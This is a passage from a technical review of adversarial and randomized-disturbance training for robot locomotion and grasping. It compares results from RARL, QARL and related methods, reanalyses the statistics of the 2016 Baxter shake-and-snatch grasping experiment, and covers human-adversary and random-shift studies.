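Training can also include the adversary's past strategies. In fictitious self-play, the adversary sometimes uses its latest strategy and sometimes an average of its past ones. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021) cites an earlier comparison in which this method led to less overfitting than RARL. The method worked best when the adversary was also rewarded for keeping its disturbances small, which made them more realistic.

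### Changed friction with no adversary present

Overfitting matters less if the policy still copes better with ordinary changes in its surroundings. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two ways, both without an adversary. They tuned every method on a grid of masses and frictions, then tested it on eight held-out versions of each robot's world, in which some parts had the grid's highest friction and the rest had its lowest.

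They also trained a policy with domain randomization, drawing mass and friction from the same ranges as the grid. This gave it a considerable advantage because it trained on the tuning conditions. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, tuning | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
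| Hopper, held out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, tuning | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, tuning | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against a single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's reward on the held-out versions but slightly lowered it on the tuning conditions. Elsewhere it helped modestly or made almost no difference. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's gains were more consistent because its points of attack were picked by hand. Three adversaries did better than one in every comparison, though by only 1% to 2% on Ant. Hopper's held-out reward peaked at three adversaries and then gradually fell as the number rose to eleven, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed and each adversary got a smaller share.

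Domain randomization came first on Hopper and Ant and last on HalfCheetah. The range of friction values appears to explain the HalfCheetah result. When friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 of normal in training, the policy did well at the slippery end and much worse elsewhere. When the team retrained it on a range from 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Someone has to choose that range, and a poor choice can give worse results than no randomization.

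On Hopper, training against three adversaries and domain randomization have almost equal held-out averages, but their scores on individual versions differ widely. On five of the eight versions, the agents trained against three adversaries scored between 2080 and 2240, compared with 1560 to 1650 for domain randomization. On the other three they scored about 600, hardly better than agents trained without an adversary, while domain randomization scored 1660 to 1710. Adversarial training is designed to protect against the worst case, yet its lowest score was about 600, compared with 1560 for domain randomization. This is probably because changes to motor commands cannot imitate the friction in those three versions. If a grasping study reports only an average over its test objects, readers could miss a group of objects that the robot always drops in the same way.

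### Making the adversary stronger by degrees

To keep a strong adversary from spoiling the early stages of training, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that acts at random and slowly make it more rational. Their method, QARL, has the adversary choose each action a with a probability proportional to

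$$\exp(-Q(a)/\alpha)$$

where Q(a) is the reward the protagonist can expect after that action, and α is a setting called the temperature. Take grasp A from the jug example, which holds with probability 0.9 under a sideways pull and 0.3 under a downward one. At α = 10, the adversary pulls downward 51% of the time, which is barely more than chance. At α = 1 it does so 65% of the time, and at α = 0.1, 99.8%.

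QARL lowers the temperature in small steps as long as the protagonist's expected reward stays above a set floor. If the reward falls below the floor, QARL keeps the temperature the same or raises it again.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with RARL and three other methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises the adversary's maximum force on a fixed schedule, from zero during the first fifth of training to full strength in the last fifth, without changing how the adversary chooses its actions. Force Curriculum raises the force only as fast as the protagonist's progress allows. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the training updates to help escape poor solutions. The table shows the percentage change in reward relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), the underlying learning algorithm, trained without an adversary.

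| Method | Against an adversary trained afterwards | Changed mass and friction, no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Starting gently cannot by itself explain QARL's large lead under changed conditions, because Force Curriculum also started gently and ended up slightly worse than plain SAC. QARL may do better because its early adversary already pushes at full strength, but in random directions, so the protagonist faces varied disturbances from the start. The comparison did not include a policy trained against random pushes throughout, which would have tested this idea.

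In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others, and it coped with up to four times the wind force used in training. The RARL policy learned a poor gait and could not do this.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods build on QARL and focus on the critics, the networks that predict future reward during training. These predictions become unreliable when an adversary keeps changing what happens next. *UACER* (2025) averages the predictions of several critics and adds a bonus where they disagree. The bonus encourages exploration early on and fades as training proceeds. RACER, by Wu and colleagues, penalizes its two critics for disagreeing too much. It also weakens the adversary when the protagonist is close to failure.

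Both papers froze the finished policies and trained a new adversary against each, using five runs per method. They have two tasks in common:

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 | 253.5 | 342.0 | 299.9 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 | 292.9 | 312.6 | 310.1 |

UACER's largest relative gain was on Hopper-Hop, where it scored 96.6, compared with 14.3 for RARL and 9.4 for QARL. QARL did not outperform RARL on Walker-Run or Hopper-Hop, although its advantage had looked clear in 2023.

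The RARL and QARL scores on the shared tasks agree to the third decimal place in both papers, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and are not independent confirmations. The margins of error are also the same, but *UACER* calls them standard errors and Wu and colleagues call them standard deviations. If they are standard errors, UACER's lead over RARL on Walker-Run is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be luck; if they are standard deviations, the lead is about 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

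Lee and Lee included a control that the other studies lack, a policy trained against random pushes rather than a learned adversary. They used two balancing tasks and 20 runs per method. They then removed all learned adversaries and tested the policies under either a steady sideways force or changed masses.

On the harder task, a two-link pendulum, the random pushes beat RARL at every steady force up to 2 units and in eight of nine combinations of masses. RARL did better only at forces of 4 and 6. Lee and Lee's own method, which rewards the adversary for the damage it does relative to the size of its pushes, did better than both. Its average cost was 0.08 with no disturbance and 0.62 at a force of 2, compared with 0.91 and 2.54 for random pushes. Averaged over all the mass changes, however, its lead over random pushes was too small to distinguish from chance.

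On the single pendulum, by contrast, RARL and plain training had almost the same cost with no disturbance, 0.59 and 0.61, while Lee and Lee's method had a cost of 1.91. Training with random pushes led to a cost of 39.2 in the worst combination of masses, about twice that of plain training. Neither a learned adversary nor random force was reliably better across these two tasks, even though the tasks are closely related.

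### From running to grasping

The swap test is relevant to grasping because it doesn't depend on the robot having legs. A gripper trained against one shaking arm could overfit to that arm in the same way.

The sizes of the locomotion gains, however, such as the 8% higher reward on Walker2d, can't be used to estimate how many more objects a robot would lift. A runner that stumbles can recover and still collect most of its reward, while a dropped object usually ends the attempt. The runners' policies also receive exact joint angles and speeds, and the simulated bodies keep the same shape, whereas a grasping robot has to cope with unfamiliar objects. None of the locomotion experiments tests anything comparable to a held-out object.

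### Simulated grasping and manipulation

Few studies have trained a grasping policy against a learned adversary in simulation. In *GraspARL*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to pick objects off a moving plate while an adversary steered the plate away. They found that the arm overfitted to the current adversary, so they saved earlier versions of the adversary and gave the best arm policy a final round of training against randomly chosen ones. This is similar to training against a population of adversaries.

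*GraspARL* reports good generalization to paths the arm had not trained on. However, the learned baselines trained only on straight lines, sine waves and circles, while the tests included random paths, so any advantage over them could come solely from training on more varied motion. The experiment also used the same six objects for training and testing, so it measures how well the arm follows new movements but not how well it grasps new objects.

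Other grasping studies use a person as the adversary, or apply disturbances without training an adversary alongside the policy. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), people snatched objects from a simulated Baxter robot. *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) tested a multi-fingered hand by applying a fixed force of 2.5 newtons, about the weight of a 250-gram load, to objects it had already grasped. Applying a fixed force is a useful way to measure how securely a hand holds an object, but it does not involve searching for the direction in which the grasp is weakest.

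*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test of overfitting in a picking task. A simulated arm had to pick up a block and bring it to a target position within 50 time steps, while a second arm tried to stop it. The second arm learned to push the block off the table or reach across to obstruct the first arm. Against this opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 30% for a policy trained while the second arm stood still.

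When the second arm moved at random instead, the advantage disappeared. The adversarially trained policy succeeded a little over 64% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary one. It had partly learned to compete, for instance by shoving the other gripper aside, which has little value when the other arm isn't competing for the block. Jian and colleagues did not report how the two policies compared when the second arm was at rest, so nominal success is unknown.

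The results on their other task were more encouraging. A three-fingered claw had to turn an object by 180 degrees while an adversary interfered with its joints. The team moved the simulated policies to a physical claw and made 50 attempts per setting. Under strong random noise, the adversarially trained policy succeeded 92% of the time and the ordinary one 38%. The adversarially trained policy had not trained on this noise, so the benefit extended beyond the training adversary, although the noise acted on the same joints. Both policies succeeded every time without disturbance, so the task was too easy to show whether adversarial training raised or lowered nominal success.

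## Physical experiments with robots that shake and snatch

Researchers can easily train dozens of simulated adversaries, but physical ones are rare. The main grasping experiment with a physical adversary is still from 2016, when Pinto and colleagues had a two-armed Baxter robot shake or snatch away objects it had just picked up. The final test used real objects that were new to the robot and involved no adversary, so its results apply more directly to ordinary grasping than simulation results do.

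### One arm that shakes, another that snatches

The protagonist is the patch-scoring network described earlier, which rates 18 gripper angles for each image patch. If the grasp it chooses succeeds, the adversary acts next.

The shaking adversary uses the arm that made the grasp. It turns the gripper to one of five orientations and shakes it along one of three directions, which gives 15 possible actions. Every shake runs at two cycles per second with an amplitude of 25 millimetres, so the adversary can make the object harder to hold only through its choice of orientation and direction.

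The snatching adversary uses the other arm to push a gripper onto the held object, close its fingers and pull. It chooses from 36 actions, each combining one of nine positions with one of four angles.

Each adversary is a neural network with the same design as the protagonist's, but with 15 or 36 outputs instead of 18. Each output estimates the probability that one action will make the robot drop the object. The only input is the image patch around the grasp, rotated to line up with the gripper. This image is taken before the fingers close, so the network has no measure of how firmly they hold the object.

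The shaking adversary would rarely dislodge an object from Baxter's full grip. If the shaking is smooth, the acceleration peaks at about 4 m/s², or 40% of gravity. Two fingers that each press with 35 newtons, at a friction coefficient of 0.5, can hold about 2.5 kilograms through an up-and-down shake. The arm can lift only 2.2 kilograms, so shaking would mainly dislodge objects that can twist in the grip or that the fingers barely touch. Pinto and colleagues cut the grip force to 7 newtons while collecting adversarial data, to favour the adversary. This lowers the limit to about half a kilogram.

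### How the adversary changes the training label

With an adversary, a failed grasp still gets the label 0, but the label for a success changes from 1 to

$$y = 1-\alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi(u)$$

Φ(u) is the adversary's estimate of the probability that action u will break the grasp, and the maximum is taken over all its actions. The weight α sets how much the adversary influences training, but the paper doesn't give its value.

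For example, a robot can hold the plastic bottle by the cap or around the body. Using invented numbers and α = 0.5, suppose the adversary predicts that its best shake will break the cap hold 80% of the time and the body hold 10% of the time.

| Hold | Share of attempts the sensor counts as successful | Highest predicted chance of breaking it | Label for a success | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
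| Cap | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Body | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A network trained on the sensor alone would learn 0.95 for the cap and 0.90 for the body, so it would grasp the cap. With the adversary's labels, it learns 0.57 for the cap and 0.86 for the body, so it grasps the body. In this example, any α above about 0.08 reverses the choice.

The label comes from the adversary's prediction, regardless of what happened when the arm shook the object. A grasp that survives its shake can still get a low label if the adversary predicts that a different shake would break it. The physical outcomes are used to train the adversary, whose predictions then determine the labels. This makes good use of scarce robot time, since the robot performs one shake and gets a judgement about all 15 shakes, but the adversary's mistakes also end up in the protagonist's training labels. *Robot Learning via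 Human Adversarial Games* uses the observed outcome instead.

The rule differs from the minimax objective in a way that matters for nominal success. Suppose a grasp lifts the object with probability n, and the adversary's best action then breaks it with probability b. The probability of lifting the object and surviving that action is w = n(1 − b). If the adversary's predictions are accurate, the average label is

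$$n(1-\alpha b) = (1-\alpha)\,n + \alpha\,w$$

This is a weighted average of nominal and worst-case success. The protagonist learns only nominal success at α = 0 and only worst-case success at α = 1. In the earlier jug example, grasp B has n = 0.95 and w = 0.40, and the cautious grasp C has n = 0.75 and w = 0.70. Their weighted averages are equal at α = 0.4. The robot chooses B below that value and C above it, giving up 20 percentage points of nominal success when it switches to C. A moderate α can therefore make the robot choose a sturdier hold over a fragile one when doing so lowers nominal success only slightly, without making it choose a hold that often fails to lift the object at all.

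### The training data

Training began with about 40,000 grasps from Pinto and Gupta's earlier project, *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015). The robot in that project mostly tried random grasps, 8% of which succeeded. The network trained on this data then chose grasps for the adversarial rounds, sampling in proportion to its estimates so that it would also try doubtful ones.

In the first round, the arm shook each object at random, which gave the adversary network its first data. In later rounds, the arm used the shake that the adversary rated most likely to succeed. After each round, the team retrained the adversary and then the protagonist. The snatching rounds started from the network already trained against shaking.

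| Adversary | Rounds | Grasp attempts | Successful grasps | Grasps broken by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking | 3 | 9,000 | 2,400 | 500 |
| Snatching | 2 | 2,000 | 700 | 200 |

The adversaries broke only about 700 grasps in total, 21% of those they shook and 29% of those they snatched at. By the end, they had tested roughly 3,100 successful grasps, close to the 3,245 successes among all the random grasps in the 2015 data.

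The baseline was a network of the same kind, trained without an adversary on 56,000 grasps. The adversarially trained networks used fewer grasps, about 49,000 after shaking and 51,000 after snatching. Pinto and colleagues gave the baseline more data because they assumed that two robots working in parallel would collect grasps faster than two robots competing. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the amounts as the same.

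### Results on ten new objects

The final test used ten objects that the robot had never handled, including soft, heavy and irregularly shaped ones, with ten attempts on each. A grasp counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 30 centimetres from the table. Nothing shook or pulled at the object, so the test measured nominal success.

The team ran two versions of the test. In the low-force version, the gripper squeezed with 7 newtons, had bare fingers, and chose among grasps on 128 image patches. In the full-force version, it squeezed as hard as it could, had rubber on its fingers, and considered ten times as many patches. The table gives successes out of ten, and "snatching" means shaking followed by snatching.

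| Object | Low force: baseline | Shaking | Snatching | Full force: baseline | Shaking | Snatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Water gun 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
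| Soap bottle | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **All** | **47%** | **58%** | **65%** | **68%** | **80%** | **82%** |

The baseline's 68% is close to the result of the 2015 project, where Baxter lifted new objects to 20 centimetres in 66% of 150 attempts, so the baseline was probably not unusually weak. The adversarially trained networks beat it by 12 and 14 percentage points in the full-force version.

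Most of that gain came from shaking, which needs only one arm. At full force, snatching added only two points, both from the turtle toy, and left the other nine scores unchanged. Pinto and colleagues nevertheless present the overall gain as evidence that two robots learn more by competing than by collecting data side by side.

At full force, the baseline picked up the hand tool in all 10 attempts, while each of the two adversarially trained networks succeeded in 6 of 10. This difference could be luck, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much on a single object about 9% of the time. It could also have arisen because training against the adversary led the robot to avoid a grasp that works well in an ordinary lift.

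Some of the other changes are hard to explain by the training method. The baseline lifted the tennis pack 10 times out of 10 with a weak, bare gripper but only 6 times out of 10 with a strong, rubber-tipped one, which should have made the task easier. Perhaps considering more patches gave the network more chances to overrate a bad one. The tennis pack accounts for four of the 14 points gained at full force.

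The ring toy shows how much the hardware matters. No network ever grasped it at low force, but all of them grasped it every time at full force. Across all ten objects, the stronger grip, the rubber and the wider search together raised the baseline by 21 points, more than either adversary did.

Pinto and colleagues did not test robustness. They did not subject the baseline and the finished policies to the same shakes or snatches, and they did not train a new adversary against either. The shake-trained policy did face a new opponent when snatching began, and the snatches broke 29% of its grasps. But the baseline never faced the same snatches, so this figure cannot show whether training against shaking had helped.

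### How much ten objects can show

Pinto and colleagues report no significance tests, so the calculations that follow are a new analysis of their published counts.

Attempts on the same object are not independent, and the networks scored 0 or 10 on several of the objects. Both gains look solid if this is ignored and all 100 attempts per network are treated as independent. The difference between 68% and 82% then has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 2% of the time, and the difference between 47% and 65% has a p-value of about 0.01.

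It is safer to treat each object as one observation. At full force, the changes from the baseline to the final network, in successes out of ten, are +4, −4, +3, 0, +4, +2, +5, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.4 and their standard deviation is 2.72. The paired t-statistic divides the average by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{1.4}{2.72/\sqrt{10}}\approx 1.6$$

With ten objects, a t of 1.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. The same calculation for each comparison with the baseline gives:

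| Comparison with the baseline | Gain in points | 95% interval | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking, low force | 11 | −1 to 23 | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Snatching, low force | 18 | 4 to 32 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Shaking, full force | 12 | −8 to 32 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Snatching, full force | 14 | −5 to 33 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

The t-test assumes that the changes follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with ten small whole numbers. A permutation test avoids this assumption by randomly flipping the signs of the changes and counting how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the snatching network, that proportion is 0.19 at full force and 0.03 at low force, so the conclusion stays the same. The low-force gain is probably real for objects like these. The full-force gain may well be real too, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

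The test set may contain fewer than ten independent objects, because two of the ten are water guns. Together they account for 9 of the 18 points gained at low force and 8 of the 14 gained at full force. Without them, the gains shrink to about 11 and 7.5 points. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning how to hold a toy gun.

The tables also show only one trained network per condition, and no test on these counts can correct for that. In the RARL experiments on simulated robots, the same method gave quite different results from different random starting points. If grasping networks vary in the same way, a second baseline trained on the same 56,000 grasps might have scored 60% or 75%. The p-values apply to these particular networks and are weak evidence of how reliably the method works.

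### What else could have raised success

Suppose the gain is real. It could still have come from something other than a learned adversary.

The weak grip is one possible explanation, particularly in the low-force test. The robot gathered all of its adversarial data at 7 newtons, the same force as in that test. The baseline relied largely on the 2015 grasps, which came from a gripper with rubber on its fingers, and the paper doesn't give the grip force for the baseline's other 16,000 grasps. The adversarially trained networks may therefore have done better in the low-force test partly because they were trained on data gathered at that force, and a weak grip exposes bad holds even without shaking. This objection applies less to the full-force comparison, where the networks had no such advantage, but that comparison has weaker statistical support.

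Shaking could also have improved the labels by making the success test stricter, and a fixed or random shake might have done that just as well. Pinto and colleagues used random shakes only to start training the adversary. They did not train a network on random shakes throughout, or report whether the learned shakes broke more grasps than random ones. With only 15 actions, all equally vigorous, learned shakes may have had little advantage over random ones.

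Later grasping systems use a fixed test instead of a learned adversary. Murali and colleagues labelled simulated grasps with one standard shaking routine. Their system reached an 81% success rate on a real robot that picked objects from tables, baskets and shelves, compared with 53% and 64% for two earlier systems. This shows that a robot can grasp well without a learned adversary, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shaking, because the systems also differed in network design and training data. *GraspGen-X* (2026) also labels grasps in simulation, but covers more than two billion grasps with many different grippers.

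Another possible cause is that the current policy chose the grasps in the adversarial rounds. A network learns a lot from failed grasps that it had predicted would succeed, and random attempts rarely produce those. Pinto and Gupta had already seen this benefit in their 2015 project, which used no adversary. One round of about 2,000 grasps chosen by the network raised its accuracy in predicting the outcomes of held-out grasps from 76.9% to 79.3%, a bigger improvement than 20,000 random grasps had brought. Further rounds brought almost no improvement.

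*QT-Opt* (2018) reported a larger improvement in real grasping without using an opponent. Google's system succeeded on 87% of attempts with unfamiliar objects after training on 580,000 stored grasps, and on 96% after further training that included 28,000 grasps by its latest policy. This cut the failure rate by more than two thirds. Seven robots made 102 attempts each in this test, for a total of 714, compared with Baxter's 100.

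Murali and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. Their system has one network that proposes grasps and another that scores them. They trained the scorer either on a standard set of simulated grasps or on a set of about the same size proposed by the first network, and labelled both sets with the same shake test. The scorer trained on the standard set did 6.5% worse on a measure that combines how many chosen grasps succeed with how much of the object they cover. Its training data did not include the proposing network's typical mistakes, such as fingers that slightly overlap the object.

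Whether this explains the Baxter result depends on how the robot chose the baseline's extra 16,000 grasps, which the paper does not describe. The 2015 collection contains 50,567 grasps, so at least 5,400 of the baseline's 56,000 must have come from elsewhere. If the extra 16,000 were random and succeeded 8% of the time, they added about 1,300 successes, compared with 3,100 from the 11,000 adversarial attempts. The baseline would then have had more data but fewer useful examples. If the baseline's own policy chose them, the comparison is a much fairer test of the adversary.

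The effect of snatching is even harder to isolate, because nobody trained a network against snatching alone. The snatching network had already trained against shaking, and it had 2,000 more grasps to learn from than the shaking network. At low force, its success rate fell from 58% to 55% and then rose to 65%. Two more rounds of shaking might have produced the same rise.

The shaking results showed a similar dip. After the first round of about 3,000 attempts, low-force success was 43%, below the baseline's 47%. It then rose to 52% and 58%. The results do not include the network trained only on the original 40,000 grasps, so it is unclear whether the first round lowered the success rate or the rate was already low.

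A better experiment would start several networks from the same 40,000 grasps. Each network would then make the same number of new attempts, chosen by its current policy, at the same grip force. The only difference would be what happens after a successful grasp: nothing, a fixed shake, a random shake, or a shake chosen by a learned adversary. The experiment would also need more objects. If the gain varied between objects as much as it did at full force, about 30 objects with ten attempts each would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 14 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take more than 230 objects.

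### Later experiments with two robots

Nobody, including the original team, appears to have published a replication of the Baxter experiment as of December 2026. *Data Centric Robot Learning*, Pinto's 2019 doctoral thesis, presents adversaries as a way to get more out of limited robot data. In the closest later study of grasping with a second arm as the adversary, Jian and colleagues simulated the two-arm contest and used a physical robot only for the claw-turning task.

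Aljalbout (2021), in *Dual-Arm Adversarial Robot Learning*, argued for taking the idea further but reported no experiments. In the proposal, a "trainer" arm resets the task after each attempt, varies the starting position and sometimes interferes, while a "trainee" arm learns. Because the system tracks both arms, it can prevent collisions, and the trainer can hold an object in positions that a table does not allow. However, the laboratory has to buy, calibrate and maintain a second robot, and the trainer needs some grasping skill before it can train the other arm. A person also has to fetch objects that fall out of reach of both arms.

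Physical experiments also take a lot of robot time. At the 2015 project's rate of about 50 seconds per attempt, the 11,000 adversarial attempts would take about 150 hours, not counting the time spent shaking and snatching. The simulator behind *GraspGen-X* tests about 20,000 grasps per hour on a single graphics processor.

A later physical study, *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), compared a robot that interferes with one that helps, although the task was not grasping. A 56-centimetre humanoid hung from an industrial arm by elastic ropes and learned to swing as high as it could by moving its legs. For part of the training, the arm moved by up to 5 centimetres, either in time with the swing to amplify it or against the swing to damp it. Both kinds of movement led to better swinging than a still arm did, but amplifying the swing worked best. Hu and colleagues think this help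 let the humanoid experience good swings early, so that it learned what to aim for.

The opposing arm in that study followed a script instead of learning, and the team trained only three policies per condition. Help may also be more useful for swinging than for grasping. Even so, the result suggests that a second arm might teach more by steadying an object than by snatching it, a possibility the Baxter study did not consider.

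In the same study, the humanoid learned to walk on a treadmill while the arm held it partly upright. It fell often and learned slowly when it had little support from the start. Generous support throughout training let it do well, but it collapsed when the team reduced the support for testing. Gradually lowering the support worked best. This approach resembles simulated curricula that gradually strengthen an adversary.

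Learning robots also compete physically in tasks other than grasping, but their training now happens largely in simulation. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a machine costing less than $2,500 with two motorized players for Klask, a tabletop game in which each side uses a magnet to hit a ball towards the other's goal. They trained the players in a simulator, against a pool of their own earlier versions, because they considered training on the hardware impractical. Twenty million steps took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

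The policies worked on the real robot only after the team fitted a model of its motors to about 12 minutes of recorded movement. Even with training against a good opponent, policies trained in simulation with idealized motors and domain randomization failed immediately because they sent commands the hardware could not follow.

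## Disturbances by people and random forces

Using a second robot arm as an adversary is expensive. In a simulator, a person at a keyboard can disturb the grasp instead. Random pushes are simpler still because they don't require learning where a grasp is weakest. Researchers have tried both, and random disturbances are now common in training for multi-fingered hands.

### A person as the adversary

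In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang, Pinto and colleagues asked 25 people to pull objects out of a simulated Baxter robot's gripper. The robot chose a planar grasp using a network already trained on other objects. If the grasp succeeded, the participant pressed a key to pull the object up, down, left, right, inwards or outwards. The researchers fixed the force for each object so that a pull would break an unstable grasp but not a stable one.

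The experimenter told participants to make the robot fail as often as possible, but did not say that it was learning from them. After ten practice pulls, each participant worked with one object, always in the same orientation, for 45 grasp attempts. This took about ten minutes. Five people worked with each of the five objects.

The network's training label for each attempt was

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grasp fails}\\ 1 & \text{if the grasp survives the pull}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if the person snatches the object}\end{cases}$$

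Unlike the labels in the physical Baxter experiment, these depend on the result of one pull, so the choice of pull matters a great deal. Suppose a hold gives way in only one of the six directions, and α = 0.5. Someone who pulls at random picks that direction one time in six, which gives an average label of about 0.92, while someone who sees the weakness and always pulls that way gives the hold a label of 0.5. Duan and colleagues therefore expected people, who can judge an object's shape, to be better adversaries than a network that has to discover the weak direction by trial and error.

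The experiment compared the human-trained policies with one that had no adversary and one that faced an adversarial network. Each policy made 50 attempts on its training object, and a script applied a random disturbance after each grasp. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before the disturbance (nominal success) and after it.

| Object | No adversary | Simulated adversary | People (average of five) | Range before disturbance, people |
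|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 14 / 4 | 60 / 38 | 67 / 40 | 64–74 |
| Stick | 50 / 18 | 64 / 54 | 93 / 67 | 90–100 |
| T-shape | 52 / 34 | 76 / 54 | 64 / 47 | 52–78 |
| Half-nut | 40 / 36 | 42 / 38 | 40 / 36 | 40 |
| Round nut | 80 / 40 | 54 / 50 | 72 / 46 | 52–84 |
| **Average** | **47 / 26** | **59 / 47** | **67 / 47** | |

On average, training against people raised nominal success by 20 percentage points, and training against the simulated adversary raised it by 12. With either adversary, success after a random disturbance rose by about 20 points.

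The round nut is the exception. With the simulated adversary, success after a disturbance rose from 40% to 50%, but nominal success fell from 80% to 54%. This looks like the trade-off in the jug example, but each condition had only one training run, so it could be chance.

### Why some objects gained and others did not

The gains were largest for the bottle and the stick. Duan and colleagues explain that the robot could pick these up with a weak hold, so without an adversary it kept getting a success label of 1 for bad grasps and learned slowly. The two nuts have curved areas that are easy to hold firmly, and the policy trained without an adversary happened to find them.

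An adversary should help most when few of the grasps that lift an object are also stable. If only one in ten is stable, training a robot on lifts alone does nothing to favor that one, but if eight in ten are, the robot will probably learn a stable grasp without an adversary.

This explanation fits the stick better than the bottle. The policy trained without an adversary lifted the bottle in only 14% of test attempts, so it usually failed before any disturbance. Much of the improvement on the bottle came from learning to lift it.

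The half-nut results suggest that the tests are less informative than 50 attempts would normally be. All five human-trained policies and the one without an adversary scored 40% before the disturbance and 36% after it. Six policies tested independently would almost never produce identical counts. More likely, the policies had all settled on the same grasp and the test repeated the same conditions.

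Duan and colleagues report that people's advantage over no adversary was statistically significant, with p = 0.001 before the disturbance and p < 0.001 after it, but they advise caution because the effect differed so much between objects. Another problem is that the test had to estimate the variation between training runs entirely from the human-trained policies. Its degrees of freedom correspond to 35 policies, with 25 trained by people and five in each of the other two conditions, which had only one policy per object.

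That variation can be large. On the T-shape, three people's policies had nominal success rates of 52% to 56%, and the other two reached 78%. If each object counts as one observation, as in the analysis of the Baxter results, the p-values are about 0.17 for the gain in nominal success and 0.09 for the gain after a disturbance.

### People compared with a learned adversary

The people did not differ significantly from the simulated adversary, and the two averages after a disturbance are almost the same. This is partly because a pull in nearly any direction dislodged a weakly held bottle, so understanding its shape gave people little advantage. People had their clearest lead on the stick, where several grasps gave way only to a pull along its length and the simulated adversary wasted attempts on other directions.

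Some participants were also poor adversaries. One began with effective pulls on the stick but later tried a wider variety, all of which failed. This participant later explained that they had stopped using some pulls because those seemed challenging for the robot. Others adapted well. When the robot learned to resist outward pulls, one participant switched to pulling right until the robot could resist that too. Such switching could reduce overfitting to a single predictable adversary, but the study did not include a swap test to check this.

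In a second experiment, the robot trained on all five objects in random positions and orientations, with one of the researchers as the adversary. After 200 attempts, it lifted the object 52% of the time and still held it after a random disturbance 34% of the time. A policy trained against the simulated adversary for the same number of attempts scored 28% and 22%. The gap is large, but it comes from one run of each method, and the human adversary knew the system well. Duan and colleagues give no result for training without an adversary in this setting, so the experiment does not show whether either adversary helped.

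Both experiments ran in simulation, and the robot was tested on the same objects it trained on. The results show that a few dozen well-chosen pulls can teach a network to avoid weak grasps on a familiar object. Neither experiment measured success on held-out objects or on a physical robot, where people could also twist, jerk or tug harder than the keyboard allowed.

### A target that moves at random

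*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a physical robot, but the disturbance comes before the grasp. The robot, a Galaxea R1 humanoid, has to take an object, such as a red plug, out of a deep bin and put it in one of two neighbouring bins. It learns by imitating example movements, mostly from a simulator.

To generate a training example, a motion planner brings the simulated gripper to a point just short of the object. The simulator then suddenly moves the object by between 2 and 20 centimetres along each horizontal axis and turns it to a random angle. The planner must find a new approach, and this recovery becomes part of the example. The simulator can disturb the object up to three times before the fingers close.

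Dong and colleagues call these examples adversarial, but the shifts are random, so the method is closer to domain randomization. It also teaches the robot to re-aim when an object moves, rather than to keep its grip when something pulls on the object.

The team trained two policies, ACT and a larger pre-trained model called π0. Each version of each policy made 20 real-world attempts from the same set of starting arrangements. In the disturbance test, a person abruptly moved the object while the robot was working. The table gives the results for π0.

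| Training data | Undisturbed, first attempt | Undisturbed, within three attempts | Person moves the object, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without shifts | 45% | 55% | not reported |
| Simulation with shifts | 60% | 70% | not reported |
| 35 human demonstrations | 70% | 70% | not reported |
| Demonstrations and simulation without shifts | not reported | not reported | 25% |
| Demonstrations and simulation with shifts | 65% | 85% | 60% |
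| The same, with more realistic images | 75% | 95% | 60% |

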